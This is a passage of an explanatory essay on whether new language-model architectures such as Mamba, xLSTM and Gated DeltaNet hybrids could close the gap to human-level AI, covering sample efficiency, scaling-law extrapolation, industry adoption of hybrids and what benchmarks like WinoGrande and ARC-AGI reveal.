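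Marcus's and Byrnes's predictions held up better for abilities that require a system to cope alone with an unfamiliar situation for a long time. Those abilities are also harder and more vaguely defined, so this success is weaker evidence than it seems. In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used for the future of language models. He now compares them to chess programs, which improve with every version and will never take over the world. He expects language models to keep improving at some things and stay bad at others, so steady gains by Transformers or Mamba are no evidence against him. His position is consistent, but hard to test until someone builds either a language model that can run a company or the rival kind of system he predicts.

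### Learning from little data

The most common gap raised is sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) collects the usual comparisons. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. A person can become competitive at the video game StarCraft II in less than a year, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of human games and then played against itself for 13,300 years.

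The same essay argues that these comparisons are unfair, because a person comes to a new task with inherited abilities and years of experience. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by making ladders and monsters look like plain blocks. People needed more than 20 minutes to finish with the main visual cues hidden, compared with less than 2 in the original game. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours also relies on nearly two decades of seeing and moving.

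Byrnes accepted this point in the comments but proposed a harder test. An algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with books and videos, and then get 30 hours in a real car. He wrote that no existing general algorithm would learn to drive this way, because car companies would already be using one that could. The essay's author gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method, with about two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver.

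Others suspect that people learn from less because their brains are so large. Bigger networks do get more from each example, but a calculation suggests that the benefit is limited. The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

When developers split their compute optimally between model size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term would vanish, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* rounds this to ten and compares it with a gap of between a thousand and a million.

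However, the formula measures only how well a model predicts text, which people do much worse than language models. A small fall in loss might also greatly improve how fast a model learns a new task. Readers raised both objections when Patel used the same estimate in a June 2026 essay. Based on the calculation, size alone is unlikely to close the gap in text prediction, but the calculation is weak evidence about learning a job.

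The many sights and sounds a child takes in don't fully explain the difference either. Byrnes points out that people who are deaf and blind can be just as intelligent as others. Gwern makes a similar argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but proposes changing how developers train existing kinds of network. They would train extremely large networks with unusually big parameter adjustments, hoping the networks would find general rules instead of memorizing examples. If that worked, developers could produce the missing learning ability without using Mamba or copying the brain.

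Developers can also work around poor sample efficiency when millions of users need the same skill, because they can train a system once and copy it. Waymo's driving software needed more than 200 million miles on real roads, far more than any person drives, but the company can copy the result into every car. Poor sample efficiency matters much more when the necessary experience exists only once, as with a company's unwritten habits or the first months of a new field of research.

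### Learning on the job

Tworek hopes to build a new architecture that can learn during use, an ability usually called continual learning. In a March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues in effect that copying what people wrote can't teach a model to keep learning as they do. A model with frozen parameters can write notes or consult a database, but he doesn't count this as real continual learning.

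A reader called that restriction arbitrary, since a system that keeps gaining knowledge by any means is still learning. The reader also cited Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that turns a document into a small set of additional parameters, so the model can use the document's contents without rereading it. The method helps a model remember facts, which is the easier part of the problem.

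Unlike people, copies of an AI could in principle pool what they learn. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a single model doing thousands of different jobs, and learning from all of them, might become superhuman without any further improvement to its algorithm.

### Gradual or sudden arrival

LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive slowly rather than in a single event, because researchers would have to develop world models, memory and planning one after another. Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, and he expects developers to release it gradually. Byrnes gave a similar range in 2025, "probably 5 to 25 years", but he thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people at nearly everything within two years, or even within a single training run.

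Byrnes argues that a language model gets much of human knowledge almost at once by imitating text, so it becomes useful early, but further progress is then harder. A brain-like learner has to work everything out for itself. It would look worse than existing models until it could handle language and ideas, and Byrnes sees nothing that would stop its progress at that point. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples. Reaching the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work.

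Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need only about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, or around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training the largest Mamba-3 models in the standard tests took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Byrnes's figure is only about 20 times that, and a small research group could afford it. He guesses that going from "clearly relevant" to superhuman would take at most 30 person-years of research.

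If Byrnes is right, a lack of impressive benchmark results would not show that human-level AI is far off. The system that eventually surpassed people might have no impressive scores a year earlier, and a chart of Mamba's progress would show nothing unusual. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely go undiscovered for long, but he gives exceptions as simple as wheels on suitcases.

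One long reply to his post argues that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers would run them on the large clusters they already own, combine them with language models and let them imitate people where that helps, so the method would add to existing trends rather than appear suddenly. The reply also disputes the analogy with board games. Programs took years to move through the range of human skill in chess and Go, and even AlphaZero's method probably needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

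The time needed to increase training compute by a factor of 300 depends on how much the first capable version uses. If that version already fills the world's largest data centres, its developers would need more than three years, even at the recent rate of fivefold growth a year. If it runs on a few dozen chips, they could rent the additional chips within weeks.

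## Do gains in small models hold in large ones?

Training GPT-4 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute as training one of the largest Mamba-3 models in the standard tests. Nobody can afford to try every new architecture at that scale, so researchers train small models and extrapolate. How far they can trust the result depends on which part of the scaling law the architecture changes. A smaller constant brings the same gain at every scale, while a larger exponent brings a gain that grows with scale.

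### Constant and growing gains

If a new architecture has a different constant, A′, and a different exponent, α′, but the same E, it matches the old one when

A·C^(−α) = A′·(C/f)^(−α′)

Solving for the compute-equivalent gain, f, gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute when α′ is larger than α. For example, suppose α = 0.093, α′ = 0.103, and the two designs do equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. C is then raised to the power 1 − 0.093/0.103, or about 0.097, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.25.

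| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a 5 percent smaller constant (α = 0.093) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gain from an exponent of 0.103 instead of 0.093 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the design with the larger exponent needs twice as much compute as its predecessor, so a team that tested only small models would reject it. The team could also make the opposite mistake and adopt a design with a smaller constant and a smaller exponent, which is better in small models but worse in large ones.

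Constant gains are the more common kind, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). The two exceptions it names are the Transformer's improvement on the LSTM and the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few for each token.

### The Transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues measured the first of these exceptions directly. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text in 128-token stretches, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. Putting these into the formula gives a power of about 0.28, so the Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

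The gap widened even within this narrow range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted lines to estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, they estimate a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer trained with the pre-2022 split of compute between model size and data.

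They also built a Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so years of work on these components had brought a gain that was roughly constant across scales. In small models, all the tested changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer together saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured savings gives a higher figure, 21.7, because the gains overlapped.

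The large totals depend on a long extrapolation. By the usual estimate, the biggest Transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 60,000 times less than the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²². Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered give a combined 3,360-fold gain at that budget. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, and the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

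Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* attributes the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, so the short training texts could have made the gap smaller than it would be with longer ones. The finding that the gain grew is more reliable than any estimate of its size.

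### Progress depends on the baseline

If an architecture's advantage grows with compute, the speed of progress is hard to define. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute, and nobody invents anything. An LSTM would still need a larger multiple of the Transformer's compute each year to match its loss, because the gap between them widens as the loss falls.

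Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency gains for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. But they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so growth against that baseline is zero. A chart of algorithmic progress can therefore keep rising even if developers have stopped finding better algorithms.

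If Mamba beats an LSTM, or a Transformer built to a 2017 recipe, that is little evidence of how much it would help a laboratory that already has the best current Transformer. Few papers on new architectures include the relevant comparison, which is with a modern Transformer at several sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could delay the discovery of a transformative design as well as its use, because its gains may look modest in small models. People who expect a large architectural gain can fairly cite this to explain why small tests haven't found one. But someone could explain any design's mediocre results the same way.

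### Early tests at larger scale

In 2022, alternatives to the Transformer had a discouraging record at scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures using more than 100 models trained at Google, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. It fitted a line to each architecture's performance against compute. The plain Transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, while Performer, an early form of linear attention, had a slope of 0.25. Going from 223 million to 738 million parameters improved the Transformer's text-prediction score by 8.4 percent, and a similar increase improved Performer's by 2.7 percent.

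The ranking also changed with model size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a loss of 2.45, against 2.47 for the plain Transformer. At the largest size, the plain Transformer had the lower loss, 1.49 against 1.55, although it used less computation per pass.

The slopes were not a reliable guide to success at large scale either. Switch Transformer, the study's mixture-of-experts design, had a slope of only 0.23, yet mixture-of-experts models later became a standard way to build large systems. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled their largest Switch model badly. Performer's failure also doesn't show that Mamba or DeltaNet would fail, since Performer had neither Mamba's selective forgetting nor DeltaNet's error-correcting updates.

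NVIDIA ran the first large test of Mamba itself. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared models of about 8 billion parameters trained on the same data with the same settings. The longest runs covered 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the compute of the largest Mamba-3 models in the standard tests.

The results for pure Mamba models depended on the task and on how long the models were trained. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba and Mamba-2 did as well as the Transformer on five common-sense and science tests. But on MMLU, a four-choice test of school and professional knowledge where guessing would give 25 percent, they scored 28.0 and 29.2 percent, while the Transformer scored 46.3. The Mamba models apparently contained the knowledge, because they matched the Transformer when they rated the text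 of each answer instead of choosing a letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored almost as well as the Transformer on MMLU, with 48.7 percent against 50.1.

More training did not solve the Mamba models' recall problem, which persisted in the Mamba-2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. When asked to find a person's number in a list of names and telephone numbers, the Transformer was right almost every time for lists of up to 4,096 tokens. The Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, often producing a number that shared several digits with the correct one. A fixed-size memory would fail this way if its entries interfered with one another.

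Adding a little attention removed most of the disadvantage. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast with long inputs. It still did worse than the Transformer on some other tasks, such as answering questions that required information from several documents. The average lead at this scale is good evidence that the advantage of hybrids isn't confined to tiny models, but a result at a single size can't show whether the advantage grows as models get larger.

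### Newer scaling studies

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest scaling studies of any alternative to the Transformer. It compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a modernized LSTM with a fixed-size memory, using 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer at every level of compute tested. The researchers include the xLSTM's developers, and their Transformer baseline followed the design of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

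Their explanation for the gain matters more than the ranking. When each model has the ideal amount of data for its compute, an xLSTM and a Transformer of the same size reach about the same loss. But the xLSTM needs less computation per token, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. The gain therefore seems to come from using less computation to process the training text, which in most runs came in stretches of 8,192 tokens.

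A gain of this kind can shrink as models grow. In a typical Transformer, comparing tokens with one another increases the rest of the computation by a fraction of roughly *n*/(12*d*), where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *d* is the network's width, or how many numbers represent each token. At 8,192 tokens, the increase is about 67 percent for a width of 1,024, 17 percent for 4,096 and 4 percent for 16,384. Avoiding these comparisons therefore saves a smaller share of a larger model's computation, unless its developers also train it on longer texts, as many do for agents that work through very long tasks.

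*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most informative test of a hybrid because it combines a scaling study with a large training run. The researchers started from Olmo 3, an open Transformer with 7 billion parameters. Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 can look back at only the most recent 4,096 tokens. The researchers replaced those with Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, which took more than 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5 times, and the same MMLU score with 49 percent fewer, a gain of about 2 times.

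Results on other tasks were less even. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored 3.7 points higher in mathematics but 2.5 points lower in coding. The coding deficit disappeared after a further stage of training, although the hybrid remained slightly behind on one coding test that the developers had not used while building Olmo 3. On a test of recall and reasoning in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led by 14.1 points. Part of this lead came from a different way of handling token positions. With Olmo 3's own method, the hybrid led by 6 points.

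In the accompanying scaling study, Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. They fitted the formula with separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The exponents differed by no more than the statistical uncertainty. When the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture, B differed most clearly, at 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Taken alone, this difference is a useful gain, because it means that the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens at any model size ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8).

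Merrill and colleagues nevertheless project that the hybrid's savings will grow, from 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. This projection comes from a second fit, in which every number could vary between architectures. They also project growing savings in compute, but a larger exponent can't explain them. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the loss falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), which is 0.115 for their Transformer and 0.111 for their hybrid. The growth must come from the hybrid's lower fitted value of E. But E is supposed to describe how unpredictable the text is, which doesn't depend on the model. At 10²² FLOP, they expect the hybrid's loss to be 0.042 lower than the Transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

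The same formula could explain why Mamba-3's lead in loss stayed at about 0.026 as the models grew, since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. If a new architecture improves only learning from data, by lowering B, its lead is (B − B′)/D^β, which does not depend on the number of parameters. The lead should then stay constant as models grow, provided they train on the same amount of data. With the values for Olmo Hybrid, the formula gives a lead of 0.043, which is of the same order, although the two studies used different text.

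Under the formula, a new architecture's lead in loss shrinks with more training data even if the architecture still saves the same share of tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion would cut the lead to about a third. A shrinking lead therefore doesn't prove that an architecture is losing its advantage, and a lead that stays flat as training data increases could mean that the advantage is growing.

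Developers often train small models on far more text than is ideal for the training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. The evidence on how alternatives fare with such overtraining is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM's exponent stayed constant up to 2,200 tokens per parameter. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found that the lead of recurrent and hybrid models over the Transformer shrank in small models with heavy overtraining, though this was not clear from the exponents. Olmo Hybrid kept its lead at nearly 800 tokens per parameter.

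Researchers also disagree about why the hybrids do better. Merrill and colleagues argue that text contains many small computational tasks, and that an architecture able to perform more of them learns more from each token. In their theory, this lowers the constant without changing the exponent, which agrees with their fits. *Complex KDA* offers a partial test. It extends a fixed-memory layer so that a single layer can track the order of four shuffled objects, which the original can't do. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the extended version beat a Transformer at language modelling but only about matched the original. At least at that size, the added ability did not obviously help with ordinary text.

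A new layer also has to work with the other methods that large models rely on. *Routing Mamba* (Zhan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a mixture of experts to Mamba's internal layers in the obvious way usually made the model worse. When several parts of the layer shared the same choice of experts, a model using 1.3 billion parameters per token matched an ordinary Mamba that used 2.3 times as many. The paper compared it with other Mamba models, so the result doesn't show an advantage over Transformers. Hybrid models usually avoid this problem by placing the experts in their feed-forward layers, as Transformers do.

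### What developers chose

Several companies have decided the gains are large enough to build products on. The table shows what share of the layers that move information between tokens use attention. It leaves out feed-forward layers, which some developers count separately.

| Model | Fixed-memory layers | Share with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's research hybrid (2024) | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
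| MiniMax-01 (January 2025) | Lightning Attention | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 (October 2025) | Linear attention | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 (October 2025) | Linear attention | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| MiniMax M2 (October 2025) | None | All |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Mamba-2 | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 (25%) |
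| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 (25%) |

Most of these shares lie between an eighth and a quarter. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommended three to six linear layers for each attention layer, based on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and left open whether the advice would hold above 10 billion. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the two Ring models, fitted scaling curves for several proportions. Every hybrid tested did better than pure attention for the same training compute, and seven linear layers per attention layer worked well at large budgets. The developers kept some attention because linear attention alone was worse at retrieval.

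Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention for Kimi Linear. It is a version of Gated DeltaNet in which each channel of the state fades at its own rate. Siems and colleagues list later models that use it, from Moonshot AI and from three other developers, Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in an experimental release, Qwen3-Next, and then used the same kind of layer in its main Qwen line with Qwen3.5.

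### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction. Its MiniMax-01, with 456 billion parameters, was one of the first very large hybrids. In July 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* cited it as proof that hybrids could reach the size of modern language models. Three months later, MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in every layer.

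MiniMax explained its reasons publicly. Its small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, but the company found clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning in larger models. It could design new tests to reveal such a weakness and then fix it, but without expensive experiments it could not be sure that a test developed on small models would still predict the behaviour of large ones.

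The other reasons were practical. Software for full attention has had years of optimization, while linear attention often left the chips waiting for data, even in training. Its state was also more sensitive to rounding, which matters because companies store numbers with low precision to save memory. Two common ways of cutting costs also needed further work: reusing stored computation when many requests begin with the same text, and guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. MiniMax remained open to efficient attention, since it expected the benefits to grow as texts got longer.

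This is the clearest public case of a small-scale result that failed to carry over. It shows in particular that average scores can mislead, because the early tests did not measure the ability that suffered. But it is limited evidence about other designs. MiniMax published few numbers with its explanation, and MiniMax-01 used a type of linear attention whose rate of forgetting doesn't depend on the text. Its share of attention layers was also half that of Kimi Linear or Qwen3.5. Those models have newer fixed-memory layers that can correct what they have stored, and their developers judged the trade-off worthwhile after MiniMax had abandoned it.

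### What adoption shows

Adoption is good evidence that hybrids can cut the cost of running a model while keeping its quality similar. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a common type of attention layer in a model like Olmo 3 stores 128 MiB, while one of their Gated DeltaNet layers stores about 1 MiB. Using less memory lets a company serve more users on the same chips. Companies would have little reason to adopt hybrids for this saving if the models became noticeably worse at the work customers pay for.

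The adoption of hybrids is much weaker evidence that architecture makes models more capable. Qwen3.5 differs from earlier Qwen models in its data, size and training as well as its layers, so its scores don't isolate the effect of Gated DeltaNet. A company that cares mainly about the price of long answers would adopt a hybrid even if it learned no more from its training data. Adoption also doesn't show whether any gain in capability grows with scale, because companies rarely train a second flagship model with full attention to compare the two.

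The controlled comparisons suggest that hybrids train perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as Transformers, and that this gain lasts up to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. OpenAI used about a hundred times as much compute to train GPT-4. No public study has shown any of these designs improving faster with compute than a modern Transformer, as the Transformer once improved faster than the LSTM.

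## What benchmark gains say about distance from human ability

A benchmark gain, even one that holds at every scale, brings human-level AI closer only if the benchmark measures something that people can do and current systems can't. Papers on new architectures mostly use tests that frontier models mastered years ago. Companies judge frontier models on much harder tests, on which a model the size of Mamba-3 would probably score close to zero.

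### Tests for comparing architectures

Mamba-3's average comes from seven short tests. The table describes four of them, with an invented question of the same kind for each.

| Test | What the model does | Example | Score by guessing | Questions in one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predicts the last word of a passage from a novel | Anna hands Tom her violin, and a few lines later he starts to tune the … | Near 0% | About 52 |
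| HellaSwag | Picks the likeliest of four continuations | A man covers his car in soap. Does he then rinse it, paint it, eat lunch on it or fold it? | 25% | About 100 |
| PIQA | Picks the better of two ways to do something practical | To dry wet shoes, stuff them with newspaper or with damp leaves? | 50% | About 18 |
| WinoGrande | Decides which of two things fills a blank | The sofa didn't fit through the door because the … was too narrow. | 50% | About 13 |

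The other three are sets of multiple-choice science questions. Two come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles described below.

On the multiple-choice tests, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and marks the question as correct if the right one ranks first, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Random guessing would average about 29 percent over the seven tests, roughly half of what the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored.

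A two-point gain on WinoGrande means a model gets about 25 more sentences right out of 1,267. The sentences require some knowledge of everyday life, but a person can answer each in a few seconds. None requires the model to plan, notice its own mistake or keep working on something for a day. A model can match people on such a test and still lack most of what human-level AI requires. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, about the human level. The same model scored only 27 percent when measured against the definition of AGI proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

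Small differences can add up over a long task. If a job has 100 steps and every one must be right, raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 percent raises the chance of finishing the job from 37 to 61 percent. But WinoGrande doesn't measure success per step, and the Mamba-3 results don't show that the model with the higher average would make fewer mistakes in a long job. That model's weaker recall might cause it to make more.

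Perplexity covers more, because predicting text draws on almost everything people write about, but it is still hard to translate into a distance from human ability. The drop from the Transformer's 10.51 to Mamba-3's 10.24 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 9.8 percent instead of 9.5. Language models already predict text far better than people do, so there is no human score left to reach. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. Such a record could show whether progress is speeding up, but not how far the models still are from human ability.

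### Tests for frontier models

By late 2026, companies were judging new models largely on whole assignments. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, one assignment is to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, using its expenditure reports. In the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, the model gets a detailed brief and must find the relevant facts in several documents. If it invents a citation or gets another important fact wrong, it receives no credit on the main measure.

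IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives OpenAI's own figures for the model it released on 17 November 2026. On AA-AnalystAgent, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91 percent accuracy on a single attempt, though the model probably gets some questions right every time and others hardly ever. An employer who saw only a 91 percent score might think the model could work unsupervised, even though it failed at least once in five attempts on more than a third of the questions.

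Researchers can't usefully compare a small Mamba with a small Transformer on legal or research assignments, since both would fail nearly all of them. They use WinoGrande because a small model can get part of it right. That makes sense for choosing between designs, but the result is almost no evidence of how well a model would do legal work or research, where it has to combine many abilities and sustain them.

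### Small models on ARC-AGI puzzles

Some very small models have scored well on puzzles that were hard for much larger ones. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each has a few pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In one, the input has two panels side by side, and the solver must work out that the output marks the cells filled in both. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules.

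Three small models attracted particular attention. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, developed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Samsung developed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and Pathway, the company behind Dragon Hatchling, developed BDH-CQ.

| | HRM (2025) | TRM (2025) | BDH-CQ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million | 150 million |
| Training puzzles | 800 from ARC-AGI-1 and 160 similar ones, in up to 1,000 variants each | The same 960, also in 1,000 variants | ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, four public collections of similar ones and private examples |
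| Training on the test puzzles' own examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% on public puzzles, 32% on hidden ones | 44.6% on public puzzles | 29.5% on public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2% on hidden puzzles | 7.8% on public puzzles | Not reported |
| Main limit | Can't attempt a puzzle it did not train on | Needs training for each new puzzle and gives one fixed answer | Often fails if the examples don't show the exact case it needs |

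*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, presents HRM as a brain-inspired alternative to written-out reasoning. One part of the network updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while another updates quickly and handles details. Together they produce a draft answer, which the system feeds back in and revises several times.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then looked for the source of its score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the division into planner and worker mattered little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM without special tuning and with less computation. The repeated revision mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

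Most of the score also came from training on the puzzles used in the test. HRM trained on their demonstration pairs but not on the answers it later had to give, so this was not cheating. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from its training, it still scored 31 percent. At test time, HRM receives only the new grid and an identification number, without the demonstrations, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on, whereas a person can study the examples and try it.

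*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the method to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It takes up to 16 improvement steps, each made up of three cycles. In each cycle, it updates the working numbers six times and then the draft once. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0 percent) and lower than xAI's Grok 4 (66.7 percent).

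The comparison with Gemini is uneven because TRM trained for about three days on four H100 chips, with the test puzzles' demonstrations in its training data. It also learned a separate list of numbers for each variant of each puzzle and submitted the most common answer across 1,000 variants. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the score to these variants and the voting.

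TRM's results on other puzzles show how specialized such designs can be. A version without attention solved 87.4 percent of very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000, compared with 74.7 percent for the version with attention. But it solved none of the large mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3 percent. Making the network deeper has improved language models, but it lowered TRM's Sudoku score, probably because the deeper network memorized the few training puzzles.

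TRM's result also makes the ARC-AGI-1 score hard to defend as a measure of closeness to human-level AI. TRM can't read a sentence, yet it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write programs and explain contracts. The score is much more informative about a general-purpose system than about one built just for the puzzles.

One of these objections does not apply to BDH-CQ. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the demonstrations into a recurrent memory and then works on the answer in repeated internal passes. Its parameters stay fixed, and the test puzzles are not used in its training. It can therefore attempt a puzzle it has never encountered, which makes its score of 29.5 percent more impressive in one respect than TRM's higher score.

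Pathway emphasizes BDH-CQ's cost, which it puts at $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2 percent at about $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut, roughly 11 times as much. But a later part of the same paper gives $0.00265 for a run that solved the same 118 of 400 puzzles, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper. Pathway's figure covers rented hardware, while Luna's is based on what OpenAI charges customers. The outside audit came from co-authors at Bielik AI and New York University, who reproduced the score on the public puzzles without access to the model's parameters. HRM did 9 points worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones, so testing BDH-CQ on hidden puzzles would be useful.

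Engdahl and colleagues also report where the model fails. They showed it how to sort two to four bars by height and then asked it to sort more. It was almost always right with five bars but solved only 1 of 24 cases with eight. In another test, the number of markers in a grid determined how far down a shape should move. The model solved 12 of 40 puzzles when the demonstrations included the same number of markers, and none of 120 when they didn't, even when the number fell between two in the demonstrations.

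On a separate collection of 160 puzzles with three test grids each, BDH-CQ solved all three grids in 95 puzzles and only one or two in another 52. A person who understands a rule can usually apply it to all three. The partial successes suggest that the model often learns something narrower than the rule, or applies the rule unreliably. It still learned new colour substitutions perfectly from examples, up to eight at once, so its memory does more than store finished answers. Pathway has not yet tested whether the design would work as well on language or mathematics.

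### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Frontier models have meanwhile scored far higher. By March 2026, scores on both older sets of puzzles were too near the top to separate the best systems, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals, and have to work out what each game is about by trying things.

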